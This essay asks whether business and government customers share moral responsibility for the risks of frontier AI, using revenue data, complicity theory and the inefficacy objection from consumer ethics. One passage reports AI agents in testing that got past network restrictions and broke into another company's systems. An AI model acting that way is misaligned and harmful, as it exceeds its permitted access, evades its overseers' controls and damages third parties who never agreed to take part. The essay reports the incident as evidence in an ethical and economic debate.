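# The Responsibility of Business and Government Customers for Funding Frontier AI

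## What is the case for holding AI customers responsible?

A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. These companies mostly sell access to their models, which stay on computers run by the developer or a cloud company. Customers send the model text, code or images and pay for the output. Some pay a subscription for each employee. Others pay for the amount of text the model reads and writes (consumption-based pricing), usually with no long commitment.

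An enterprise customer (a company or other organisation, as opposed to an individual consumer) or a government can buy this access in several ways. A bank, for example, can sign a contract with the developer. It can also buy the same model through a cloud provider such as Microsoft or Amazon. OpenAI and Anthropic formed partnerships with these providers to secure computing power, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology firms. Or the bank can buy a finished product, such as contract-review software, whose maker pays for the model and builds it in. Through such a product, a hospital can help fund a frontier developer without having chosen one. Cloud providers and software makers that sell on access in this way are resellers. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), several companies may stand between the developer and the user, and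 none of them controls the whole chain.

Developers compete to build more capable models sooner, and this race may leave less time for safety work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party acts sensibly for itself but together they produce a result they all dislike. A developer that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals.

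People associate the race with catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that misuse of AI or loss of control over it will do very large harm to people who are not party to the sale. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave a 16.6% chance that competition among developers and states would cause harm on that scale within five years if governments and organisations carried on as before. Saeri and colleagues present the figures as summaries of belief, and the financial threshold is fairly low, since single hurricanes have cost as much. Forecasting tournaments that used much stricter thresholds,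 such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of the risk by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%.

### The argument and its critics

The case against the customer runs as follows.

1. Frontier developers impose a serious risk on people who have not agreed to bear it.
2. Customers' money sustains this conduct.
3. Customers know this, or should know it.
4. Anyone who knowingly sustains such conduct without sufficient reason is partly responsible for it.

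So customers without a sufficient reason for their purchases are partly responsible for the risk.

Philosophers have long discussed similar arguments about factory-farmed meat and sweatshop clothing. Those industries already have victims, whereas the alleged wrong with frontier AI is exposing people to a danger that may never cause harm. That can still be wrong, just as a driver who speeds past a school acts badly even if no child steps out. But people impose tiny risks on each other all the time. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, gives the example of turning on a gas oven, which creates a very small risk of death to others but which hardly anyone thinks is wrong. The argument therefore works only if the risk from AI is serious, or at least much larger than the oven's.

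Some of the evidence that frontier AI poses serious risks comes from its developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks and writes that commercial incentives can make them more acute. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of actual harm to an outsider. AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing between May and July 2026 got past network restrictions and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had not agreed to take part. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

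Others reject this view. Semafor reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expressed surprise that public discussion was so full of doom and argued against restricting very advanced AI to a few institutions. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Cotra, the computer scientist Narayanan argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop, because systems have to fail in real conditions before they improve and people are reluctant to be the test subjects. But Amodei now reports that AI development has accelerated drastically since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously but complain that extreme optimists and extreme pessimists both distract from the real questions of responsibility.

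Another reply acknowledges the risk but weighs it against the benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects great gains in medicine and science, thinks that careful developers can make the risks very small, and calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He has a commercial interest in reassuring customers, and he reports that critics have dismissed his warnings as hype or as an attempt to shape regulation in his company's favour. His position also does not answer the whole argument. He wants the industry to slow down, and a customer who accepts that AI is worth building can still ask whether developers are building it recklessly fast.

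The rest of the argument depends on this first premise. If the risk is negligible, or if the benefits justify imposing it, there is no wrong for customers to sustain or share in. Someone who finds the premise only plausible has less reason to accept the conclusion, but the possible harm may be large enough to make the conclusion worth acting on anyway.

Some critics dispute the claim that customers' money sustains the race. Currency's *AI morality* argues that moral debate focuses on consumers even when capital has already decided the matter. OpenAI had just raised $110 billion, so a dip in its number of users hardly threatened it. But investors put up such sums because they expect sales. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that frontier AI earns money only when someone uses it in a real decision, such as approving a loan or making a diagnosis. A funding round can keep a developer going for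 a while, but eventually somebody has to buy the product. How much of the money comes from businesses and governments is a separate, factual question. Paying only for something harmless does not obviously free a customer from responsibility either. Katz imagines an agency that gives a government money earmarked for the arts while knowing that the government is carrying out ethnic cleansing, and thinks the agency is still complicit.

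What customers can be expected to know depends on how specific the knowledge has to be, but a purchasing department that follows the business press can't plausibly claim never to have heard the general warning about AI development. In July 2026, Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of competing developers, including senior executives, had asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary.

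It is much harder for a buyer to learn what a particular supplier does about the risk than to learn that the risk exists. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes developers' safety practices as often so opaque that outsiders may be unable to assess the developers' claims. *Consumer Responsibility and Obscurity* (2017), in Ethics & International Affairs, adds that a buyer needs to know that the alternative won't do as much damage or more. The buyer of an AI model can usually find out which company trained it, whereas a phone has components from many sources. But comparing AI suppliers is still difficult. Ignorance is therefore a poor excuse for overlooking the risk altogether, but a better one for choosing the wrong supplier.

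For the moral principle in premise 4, Katz uses a definition of complicity from the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, under which a person is responsible for complicity if they voluntarily contribute to someone else's wrong and believe, or should believe, that they are doing so. Such an act counts as wrong in itself but may still be justified on balance. Katz compares a mother on a tight budget who buys her daughter a cheap dress made by slaves with a shopper who could comfortably afford the fair-trade one. The phrase "without sufficient reason" allows for the same distinction among AI customers. A hospital that uses a model to find tumours earlier has a stronger reason to buy than a firm that wants more advertising copy.

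Critics worry that holding customers responsible puts the burden on the wrong people. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that blaming users is often unjustified and distracts from the companies that make easily misused tools. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues largely agreed. They gave developers and governance bodies, including governments, the highest responsibility for addressing most risks, and gave users moderate responsibility at most. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that deployers or end users would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. These are good reasons to put developers first but weaker reasons to excuse large customers entirely, since holding customers responsible doesn't have to reduce developers' responsibility. The Tech Policy Press article is also about individual chatbot users, and withholding money for the next model is a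 different kind of intervention from adjusting a finished one.

A related objection is that only governments should regulate developers. One expert in the survey wrote that governments are ultimately responsible for protecting the public. Governments can bind every developer at once, which no customer can do, and the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published similar proposals for regulation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But customers can only leave the matter to a regulator if one exists, and whether there should be one is disputed. Fortune (2026) quotes the venture capitalist David Sacks, who dismisses an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicts long queues and an advantage for China. Governments also buy AI themselves, and as customers they cannot leave the matter to anyone else.

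### Four grounds of responsibility

"Responsible" can mean several things. In the simplest sense, customers are responsible for harm they cause, so a customer is responsible if its purchase makes a catastrophe more likely or more severe. This sense is the most vulnerable to the inefficacy objection, which holds that a buyer has no duty to abstain because its single choice changes nothing.

Complicity requires less. Katz holds that knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough, even if the wrong would have happened anyway, although a very small contribution makes the buyer responsible for only a very small share of it. Some philosophers instead ask whether the buyer has joined the wrongdoer in a common project.

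Benefiting from a wrong may also make someone responsible, even if they did not contribute to it. The heir to a stolen painting, for example, may have to return it despite not having stolen it. This differs from complicity, as an example from Katz shows. Someone who takes a slave-made dress from the bin behind a shop gains from the slavery but puts no money into it. An insurer might similarly gain if AI made hospitals cheaper, even if the insurer bought no AI itself. This argument is harder to apply to catastrophic risk, because until a catastrophe happens it is unclear who is owed what. Perhaps the closest equivalent to returning the painting is spending part of the gain on making AI safer.

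The fourth ground is leverage, a buyer's power to change how a supplier behaves. Saeri and colleagues count having the skills and resources to address a risk as one part of being responsible for it, along with obligation and causal influence. There is some reason to think buyers have this power. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He adds that something similar sometimes happens with customers. This is an executive's own impression, and he gives much more detail about the effect on hiring than on sales.

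These grounds can apply to different buyers. A start-up with a small monthly bill contributes money but has almost no leverage, while a defence ministry negotiating its first large contract has plenty of leverage and may not have contributed anything yet.

They also support different conclusions, because blame for the past is different from a duty to act now. Blame depends on what a buyer knew and could have done at the time. Amodei thinks that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own. If he is right, a company that signed its first contract that year deserves little blame for it. The same company renewing in December 2026 knows about the Hugging Face incident and has heard the developers' own warnings. Causing harm, or being complicit in it, can justify both blame and a duty to stop. Leverage creates a duty even when earlier purchases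 were blameless, and benefiting innocently can too. Saeri and colleagues asked survey respondents who should address the risks, so the low scores for users are mainly evidence about the duty to act.

### Why an organisation is not a shopper

Most of the philosophy concerns individuals. Katz's main example is Carla, who considers buying one dress from a national chain. If she doesn't buy it, the chain can't tell her moral objection from an ordinary slow day. She also has limited time and money to investigate where dresses come from.

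A large organisation spends far more than a small customer, so a supplier is more likely to notice when it leaves and to ask why. It also employs lawyers, security specialists and buyers whose job is to examine suppliers. Palazzolo reports in *It’s Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren’t Biting* that big enterprise customers have been renegotiating their annual contracts with model developers. Each renewal is a new decision, made with what the organisation has learned since the last one.

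Organisations already ask hard questions during procurement, the process of choosing suppliers and setting conditions, but mostly about their own interests. Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, urges companies to insist on evidence of results before they sign and to keep a way out of the contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that buyers also ask every supplier who in its company can stop a dangerous system and who outside the company checks that decision. Adding these questions would take an organisation much less effort than Carla would need to trace a dress.

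Organisations may also have weaker reasons for buying than they think. Sweeney cites a 2026 Gartner survey in which only 22% of organisations had spread AI across several business units or put it first in their planning, while 85% of functional leaders planned to spend more on it. A company therefore can't assume that the benefits of its AI spending are large enough to justify it, although limited adoption doesn't prove that the purchases were worthless.

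Some organisations lack these advantages. A five-person firm that pays by card and accepts the developer's standard terms is closer to Carla than to a ministry or a global bank, and expecting the same investigation from it would be unreasonable.

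## How much of frontier developers' money comes from business and government customers, and what does it pay for?

Businesses supply roughly three-quarters or more of Anthropic's revenue and about half of OpenAI's. Anthropic's figures are more reliable because they come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in which an American company must disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. The filing appeared on October 26, and an amendment a week later added results for July to September. OpenAI is still privately owned, so its figures come from executives' remarks and people who spoke to reporters.

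### Who pays Anthropic

Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. About $13.1 billion of this, roughly 80%, came from consumption-based fees. Kahn (2026) attributes these fees to enterprise customers in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In the third quarter alone, the company took in almost $17 billion, more than in the previous six months and about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to figures in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

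The 80% only roughly indicates the share that businesses pay, because individual programmers also pay by consumption and companies buy subscriptions for their staff. The size of customers' bills is a better measure. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investor-research firm Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each paid at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of over $2 million each. Hardly any individual spends that much on AI, so organisations' share of revenue was at least about 74%. Some 40 million smaller customers, who must include many small firms, paid the rest, an average of about $230 each.

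Revenue is also concentrated among the largest customers. Rijo counts more than 1,900 customers spending over $1 million and about 250 spending over $10 million. The five largest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $8 billion, though none provided more than 10%. In the third quarter their share was 21%.

Anthropic used to depend much more on individual customers. In 2025, two customers each accounted for 12% of its revenue. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese-language article on a draft of the filing, puts that at about $550 million each. The largest customers now spend far more in dollars, but each accounts for a smaller share of revenue.

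Existing customers' total spending has also grown. Anthropic reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers who were paying a year ago now pay about nine times as much in total, even allowing for those who left. When customers pay by usage, their bills can grow without a new contract, as employees find more uses for the model or give it longer tasks. A company that approved a small trial in 2025 may therefore have become a substantial funder without anyone deciding that it should.

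Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its revenue over the nine months, or around $2 billion, came from people and companies violating its usage policy or commercial terms. It therefore loses sales when it enforces those rules.

### OpenAI, Google and governments

OpenAI's business began with consumers, and about 1.2 billion people use its products each week, most of them for free. Businesses provided about 40% of its revenue at the start of 2026. In the third quarter, revenue reached $10 billion, and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that business and consumer sales each contributed about half. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) puts the business share above 50%, a level OpenAI had expected to reach by the end of the year, but Friar's own description is safer to rely on.

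Most of the change seems to have happened in a single quarter. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), another Chinese-language report, relays Friar's statement that business revenue had doubled since the second quarter while consumer revenue had grown by 20%. For both growth rates to hold, businesses must have supplied about $2.5 billion, or 37%, of the second quarter's total revenue of about $6.7 billion. The business share had therefore barely moved in the first half of the year. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the growth to new models, steep price cuts and a focus on agents, which are AI systems that carry out work on their own. Business customers can evidently move large sums quickly when they have a commercial reason to.

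Google publishes nothing comparable. Its parent company, Alphabet, reports sales for its whole cloud division, including ordinary data storage and office software, and gives no separate total for its Gemini models. Google itself might struggle to calculate one. Sacra notes that the company can build Gemini into its search engine, office software, Android phones and browser. A firm that subscribes to Google's office software gets email, storage and Gemini together, and no obvious part of the price is for the model. Meta's accounts don't help either, since it earns nearly all its money from advertising.

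None of the reported revenue breakdowns separates governments from companies, but direct government revenue is probably small. In the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If a developer had received the full $200 million in the third quarter of 2026, it would have been about 1% of Anthropic's revenue for that quarter, or 2% of OpenAI's. Agencies also buy AI through cloud providers and contractors, whose purchases look like ordinary business sales, so the government share is higher by an unknown amount. Even so, governments matter more as regulators, and as customers whose approval reassures other customers, than as a source of money.

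### How resellers blur the count

A developer's accounts record who paid it, which is often not who used the model. Suppose a bank pays $100 to the maker of a coding tool, which pays Anthropic $60 for the model the tool uses. The toolmaker reports $100 in sales and Anthropic reports $60, for a total of $160, although the bank paid only $100. Adding up companies' sales therefore overstates customers' total spending, and assigning responsibility in proportion to sales would count some dollars twice.

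Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025 may have been resellers of this kind. 程 recalls an earlier report that some investors guessed they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two popular coding tools, but nobody has confirmed it. If the guess is right, the two customers were buying on behalf of many thousands of companies and programmers, and the concentration figures make demand for Claude, Anthropic's model, look more concentrated than it was. The figures would still be a good guide to the resellers' leverage over Anthropic, because both products offer models from several developers and could steer users towards another one.

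According to Sacra, Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, shifted much of its model spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a rival legal product. Lawyers who used Spellbook presumably started to fund a different frontier developer without deciding to. Spellbook did this for commercial reasons, but a reseller like Spellbook could do the same for safety reasons.

Some businesses may also pay for a model through a consulting firm. PwC, for example, uses Claude internally and builds it into work for clients, who may pay for the model as part of a consulting fee. Business and consumer money can also be hard to separate. A freelance programmer who pays for Cursor herself adds to what Anthropic earns from a business, while an office worker who buys a personal ChatGPT subscription to write work emails adds to OpenAI's consumer revenue.

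Developers record sales through cloud providers differently, which makes their revenues hard to compare. When a customer buys $100 of Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), accounting professor Francine McKenna explains that the choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's figure by 6–10%. For the third quarter that would be $1.0–1.7 billion, far too little to close the gap between the two companies.

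These indirect sales may become more common. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, Friar said that Anthropic's success had convinced her that OpenAI needs distribution deals with more cloud providers. She also said that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had previously held it back, and she expects such deals to help considerably in 2027.

### Where a dollar goes

Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving its paying customers in the first half of 2026. Kahn reports that it spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to research and develop future models. Of each dollar that customers paid, about 15 cents covered the service they received and 60 cents went towards future models. All other costs came to about 30 cents. The total is about $1.04 because Anthropic made a small operating loss, which investors' money covered.

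The $9.7 billion is probably not all computing. Sacra's figures leave only $8.9 billion for all of Anthropic's computing in those six months, including the computing used to answer customers' requests. The $9.7 billion may be the whole research budget, including salaries. In that case, research computing cost about $6.5 billion, assuming that nearly all of the $2.4 billion also went on computing. Anthropic would still have spent more than twice as much on computing to build models as on computing to serve customers.

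Each dollar spent on Claude leaves more for research than it used to. The growth rates Kahn gives for revenue and the cost of serving customers imply that this cost took nearly 90 cents of each dollar in the first half of 2025. A year later, 85 cents of each dollar was left for research and other uses.

These are averages, and an additional dollar may have a different effect. When demand exceeds the computers a developer has reserved, new customers compete with researchers for them. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Partly because of this, it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, even though sales rose by 47%. The loss also included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. A sudden rush of customers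 can leave less for research for a few months, but it also gives the developer a reason to reserve more computers for the following years.

Some of the money ends up with competing developers. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. It also rents computers from SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), that arrangement will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, and either side can end it on 90 days' notice. Google and SpaceX have to spend some of this money on chips and electricity, so not all of it is profit. But a customer that chooses Anthropic because it trusts Google or xAI less still sends them part of its money.

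### From revenue to faster development

Revenue speeds up development most directly by paying for research. The share of costs that customers cover differs greatly between developers and has changed quickly. The table compares revenue with operating costs, which exclude accounting charges for changes in the value of a company's financing. The 2025 figures come from *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), which summarises Reuters' reporting on the draft filing.

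| Developer and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of operating costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $1.3 billion | 96% |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion | 48% |

Investors paid for most of Anthropic's work in 2025, and customers paid for nearly all of it in 2026. At OpenAI, each group paid for about half in the third quarter. That estimate relies on OpenAI's adjusted loss, which may leave out some costs, so customers' true share could be lower. On this evidence, premise 2 of the previous section's argument, that customers' money sustains developers' conduct, is much stronger for Anthropic now than it was two years ago.

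Revenue also raises a developer's valuation, so investors pay more for each share it sells. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion at the end of October 2026. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February, $965 billion in May and, according to ABC15's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, although Anthropic receives nothing from the shares that existing holders offered.

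A valuation of $1.5 trillion is about 19 times Anthropic's annualised revenue. If that ratio held, a customer that spent an extra $1 million a year would add $19 million to the company's value. Selling about 5% of the company, as in November, would then bring in roughly another $1 million. By this rough calculation, the customer's $1 million would bring Anthropic about $2 million in the first year.

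But the ratio isn't stable. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offer price, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), although its sales had not changed overnight. OpenAI is seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annualised revenue, despite much larger losses. Investors consider current sales, but they are also paying for growth they expect and technology that doesn't exist yet. The calculation is therefore best read as an illustration of the mechanism, and a buyer can't use it to predict how much capital its own contract will attract.

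Third, revenue affects long-term contracts for computing. A developer has to reserve data centres and chips years before it needs them, so it has to guess how much it will be able to pay. In February 2026 Amodei said Anthropic was cautious about this because if its revenue grew fivefold in a year instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late, "then you go bankrupt" (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). A revenue forecast therefore limits how much computing the company is willing to buy. Strong sales raise the limit, and the extra computers can train bigger models or run more experiments.

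By early November, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026) gives a slightly higher total from the later prospectus. Roughly half falls due before 2031 and almost all the rest by 2045. In the week between the filing and its amendment, the commitment to Google grew by nearly $7 billion. Some of the planned capacity is less certain. Cape Fear Advisors count $213.8 billion of arrangements that either side may be able to end or that depend on another company's financing, buildings or permits. Some suppliers also borrow against their contracts with Anthropic to pay for data centres, and customers' spending gives Anthropic the confidence to sign those contracts.

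On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei told CNBC that it was difficult to predict how much computing the company would need, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026). When executives are this uncertain, each quarter's sales give them evidence of future demand as well as income. Large customers therefore have some influence over developers' plans for later years, especially if they say what they intend to buy.

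### Would investors replace the lost money?

A critic who thinks investors' money already ensures that frontier AI will be funded can still reply that a developer would make up for lost sales by selling more stock.

In the short run this is largely right. At the end of September Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. With the proceeds of its share offering it could have about $228 billion, over three times the $69.8 billion that its computing and infrastructure commitments require in the following twelve months. OpenAI shows even more clearly that investors will tolerate losses. It lost $10.9 billion in one quarter, and investors are still discussing a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At that price it could cover a year of such losses by selling about 3.5% of the company. Losing a few customers this winter would probably have no noticeable effect on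 research at either company.

The price of the stock depends partly on sales, which weakens the critic's argument. If OpenAI's valuation fell to $250 billion because its customers were leaving, it would have to sell more than 17% of the company each year to cover the same losses. Existing shareholders would resist that, and new ones would want to know when it would end. Investors can replace lost revenue cheaply if they believe the loss is temporary, but they are least willing to do so when customers are leaving for good.

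Anthropic's commitments are also too large for its savings. It owes about $447.5 billion before 2031, roughly twice what it could have after the share offering, and that excludes salaries and other expenses. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for these commitments. Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expects trouble. But Dina reports that Anthropic couldn't cancel about 80% of the $518 billion in spending described in the draft filing, or had to pay it regardless of how much computing it used.

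At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future purchases, about a fifth of what Anthropic has to pay its computing suppliers over the next year. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at short notice. To change this, Anthropic has been offering lower prices to companies that commit to minimum spending over several years. A buyer that accepts gives up some leverage and makes it easier for Anthropic to plan further ahead.

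The long contracts would also delay the effect of lost revenue. If many customers left at once, Anthropic would still have the computers it had reserved, and it could use the idle ones for research as long as it could pay for them. Development might even speed up for a while. It would slow later, when the company signed smaller contracts, raised less from investors or cancelled the arrangements it could. Lost sales in 2026 might have little effect on the models of 2027 but a much larger one on those of 2029. Anyone who hopes to slow the race by withholding money would have to wait years for the result, and other customers could take up the capacity in the meantime.

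Losing a tenth of its revenue would cost Anthropic about $7 billion a year at the third quarter's rate, which it could cover from savings for a long time. But if investors took the loss as a sign that growth was over, they might value the company a tenth lower, a drop of $150 billion. Many buyers leaving could plausibly have that effect, but it is unclear whether one buyer leaving ever could.

The critic's case is strongest for Google, which can pay for AI research out of its advertising profits. Google also trains and runs its models on its own chips, so it depends less on outside suppliers. Meta can also draw on advertising profits. If business customers stopped buying frontier AI, they would hurt Anthropic most, OpenAI next and Google much less.

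## Can a customer be responsible if its choice makes no difference?

A purchasing manager may agree that customers together pay for much of frontier AI and still see no reason to cancel her company's contract. Anthropic or OpenAI would train the same models without it, and her colleagues would lose a useful tool. The inefficacy objection is that no single customer has a large effect, even if customers as a group do.

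The objection comes from arguments about meat. In 1975 the philosopher Peter Singer popularized the argument that people should stop buying meat because their purchases cause animals to suffer. Critics replied that shoppers in a large market can't know whether their purchases have any effect, as *Against Inefficacy Objections* (McMullen and Halteman, 2018) recounts. A farmer will raise one fewer chicken only if the grocer, the wholesaler and the processor each order less, and any of them may ignore a single lost sale.

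People make the same argument about sweatshop clothing, conflict minerals and fossil fuels. Budolfson, in *Consumer Ethics, Food Ethics, and Beyond*, imagines a coffee shop whose managers force their staff to work on Thanksgiving. The managers will open again next Thanksgiving whatever one customer spends today, so a customer who stays away misses breakfast and helps nobody. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, describes the tempting thought that average global temperatures will be the same whether one driver chooses a hybrid or a gas-guzzler.

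The objection does not excuse every harm that would have happened anyway. Budolfson (2018) points out in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* that someone who joins a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the outcome would have been the same without them. But paying an AI company to summarise contracts violates nobody's rights by itself. Whether it is wrong seems to depend on what the payment leads to.

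### Small chances of large effects

Singer and two other philosophers, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan, reply that a tiny chance of a huge effect can matter as much as a small effect that is certain. They compare choices by their expected effect, which is the size of each possible result multiplied by its probability, summed over all the results. Norcross supposes that the chicken industry cuts production only when 10,000 people give up chicken, each of whom used to eat 25 a year. Each person who gives it up then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering the cut, which would spare 250,000 chickens a year. The expected effect is 25 chickens a year, the number that person would have eaten.

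The same reasoning can apply to AI. Imagine a developer that adds computing capacity in blocks costing $1 billion, and orders one each time its annual sales grow by another $1 billion. A customer spending $5 million a year provides 0.5% of the sales growth needed for an order. If it has no idea how close sales are to the next order, it should put the chance that its spending triggers one at 0.5%. The expected effect on capacity is therefore 0.5% of $1 billion, or $5 million, which is the amount the customer spends. If the developer instead ordered a $10 billion block after each $10 billion of sales growth, the chance would fall to 0.05% but the order would be ten times as large, so the expected effect would be the same.

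### Buffers

Budolfson thinks that buyers often know too much for this reasoning to work. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 T-shirts at the start of each month and has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 every month for years. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. Crossing that threshold would add 5,000 shirts, but the chance that any one buyer is customer number 18,001 is far below 1 in 5,000, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is almost zero. Richard's spare shirts are a buffer that absorbs ordinary changes in demand without changing production. Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain buffers at every stage, such as the unsold meat that wholesalers pass on to dog-food makers.

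Suppose the AI developer also keeps spare capacity, which cuts the $5 million customer's chance of triggering an order to 0.01%. The customer's expected effect is then $100,000, a fiftieth of what it spends.

Even a small expected effect on production may still be enough to make a purchase wrong. Hedden notes that if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, buying a chicken is wrong even if it adds only 0.01 chickens to production. For AI, suppose the customer gains $500,000 more from the model than from its next-best option. Without the buffer, the purchase does more harm than good if each dollar of extra capacity does more than 10 cents of expected harm to other people. The buffer raises that threshold fifty-fold, to $5. Someone who takes the higher estimates of catastrophic risk seriously might believe that the expected harm exceeds even the higher threshold.

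Several philosophers deny that buffers have this effect in practice. McMullen and Halteman argue that a buyer who knows a buffer exists still doesn't know how far away the next threshold is. If an egg producer refills a warehouse only when it is nearly empty, the warehouse determines the size of the threshold. If a supermarket always throws away some meat because tracking it better would cost too much, it will do so whatever one shopper buys. The shopper doesn't learn in either case whether the next order is near. Voters, by contrast, can learn from polls that an election isn't close.

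McMullen and Halteman also think that purchases count even when they don't fall at a threshold. A chicken left unsold today is still in the grocer's stock tomorrow and may delay a later order. This is only partly true of AI, since a developer can't store an unused hour of computing. But a payment that doesn't trigger an order this year stays in the developer's accounts and can help pay for one next year.

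Hedden adds that buffers push thresholds further apart, so crossing one becomes less likely but may have a larger effect. He also objects that Budolfson looks only at the short term. Ranchers may raise the same number of cattle the year after a small fall in price, but lower profits leave them less to invest and discourage some people from entering the business. Hedden thinks single purchases are most likely to have large effects by changing investment decisions. This fits frontier AI well, because developers reserve computing capacity years ahead and base the amount partly on sales.

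Hedden allows an exception for a producer that deliberately plans its supply so that demand stays well away from the next threshold. A single purchase would then probably not change how much it produces. He thinks such planning is unlikely for chicken, because many farms make their decisions independently. But the exception fits AI, because there are only a few frontier developers and each plans its capacity around its own customers.

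Such planning works only if the developer can predict demand. Richard could base his predictions on years of steady sales. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, and Amodei worries about misjudging its future growth. A company growing this fast passes many thresholds in a year, and a customer has little reason to think its purchase falls safely between two of them.

A purchase may still have an expected effect on production even after years of steady sales. In *Counting Your Chickens*, Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) imagine a restaurant chain that has sold between 19.9 and 20 million sandwiches every month for ten years, and that orders a million chickens a month as long as sales stay in that range. They calculate that buying one chicken's worth of sandwiches still adds more than 0.08 chickens to expected production, because ten years of records leave some uncertainty about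 next month's sales.

Isaacs and colleagues also offer an argument that does not depend on the details of any supply chain. They cite an estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farmers would raise about 760,000 more. The expected effect of a million purchases is the sum of the expected effects of each one, so each purchase must add about 0.76 chickens on average. Some purchases could have much less effect, but only if others had more. Buyers should therefore expect their own purchase to have roughly the average effect, unless they have a special reason to think it has less. A shop employee who knows the ordering policy and monthly sales might have such a reason, but most shoppers don't.

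All these replies assume that producers respond to sales. In *Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy*, Michaelson imagines a firm called Chicken Demon, whose owner enjoys killing chickens, has unlimited money and does not care how many he sells, so boycotting him saves no chickens. McMullen and Halteman think real farmers are nothing like this, because low profit margins force them to follow demand closely. Frontier developers don't face quite the same pressure, because investors cover OpenAI's losses and Google has its advertising profits. Google is therefore the closest of the three to Chicken Demon, though its executives presumably want its AI business to become profitable eventually.

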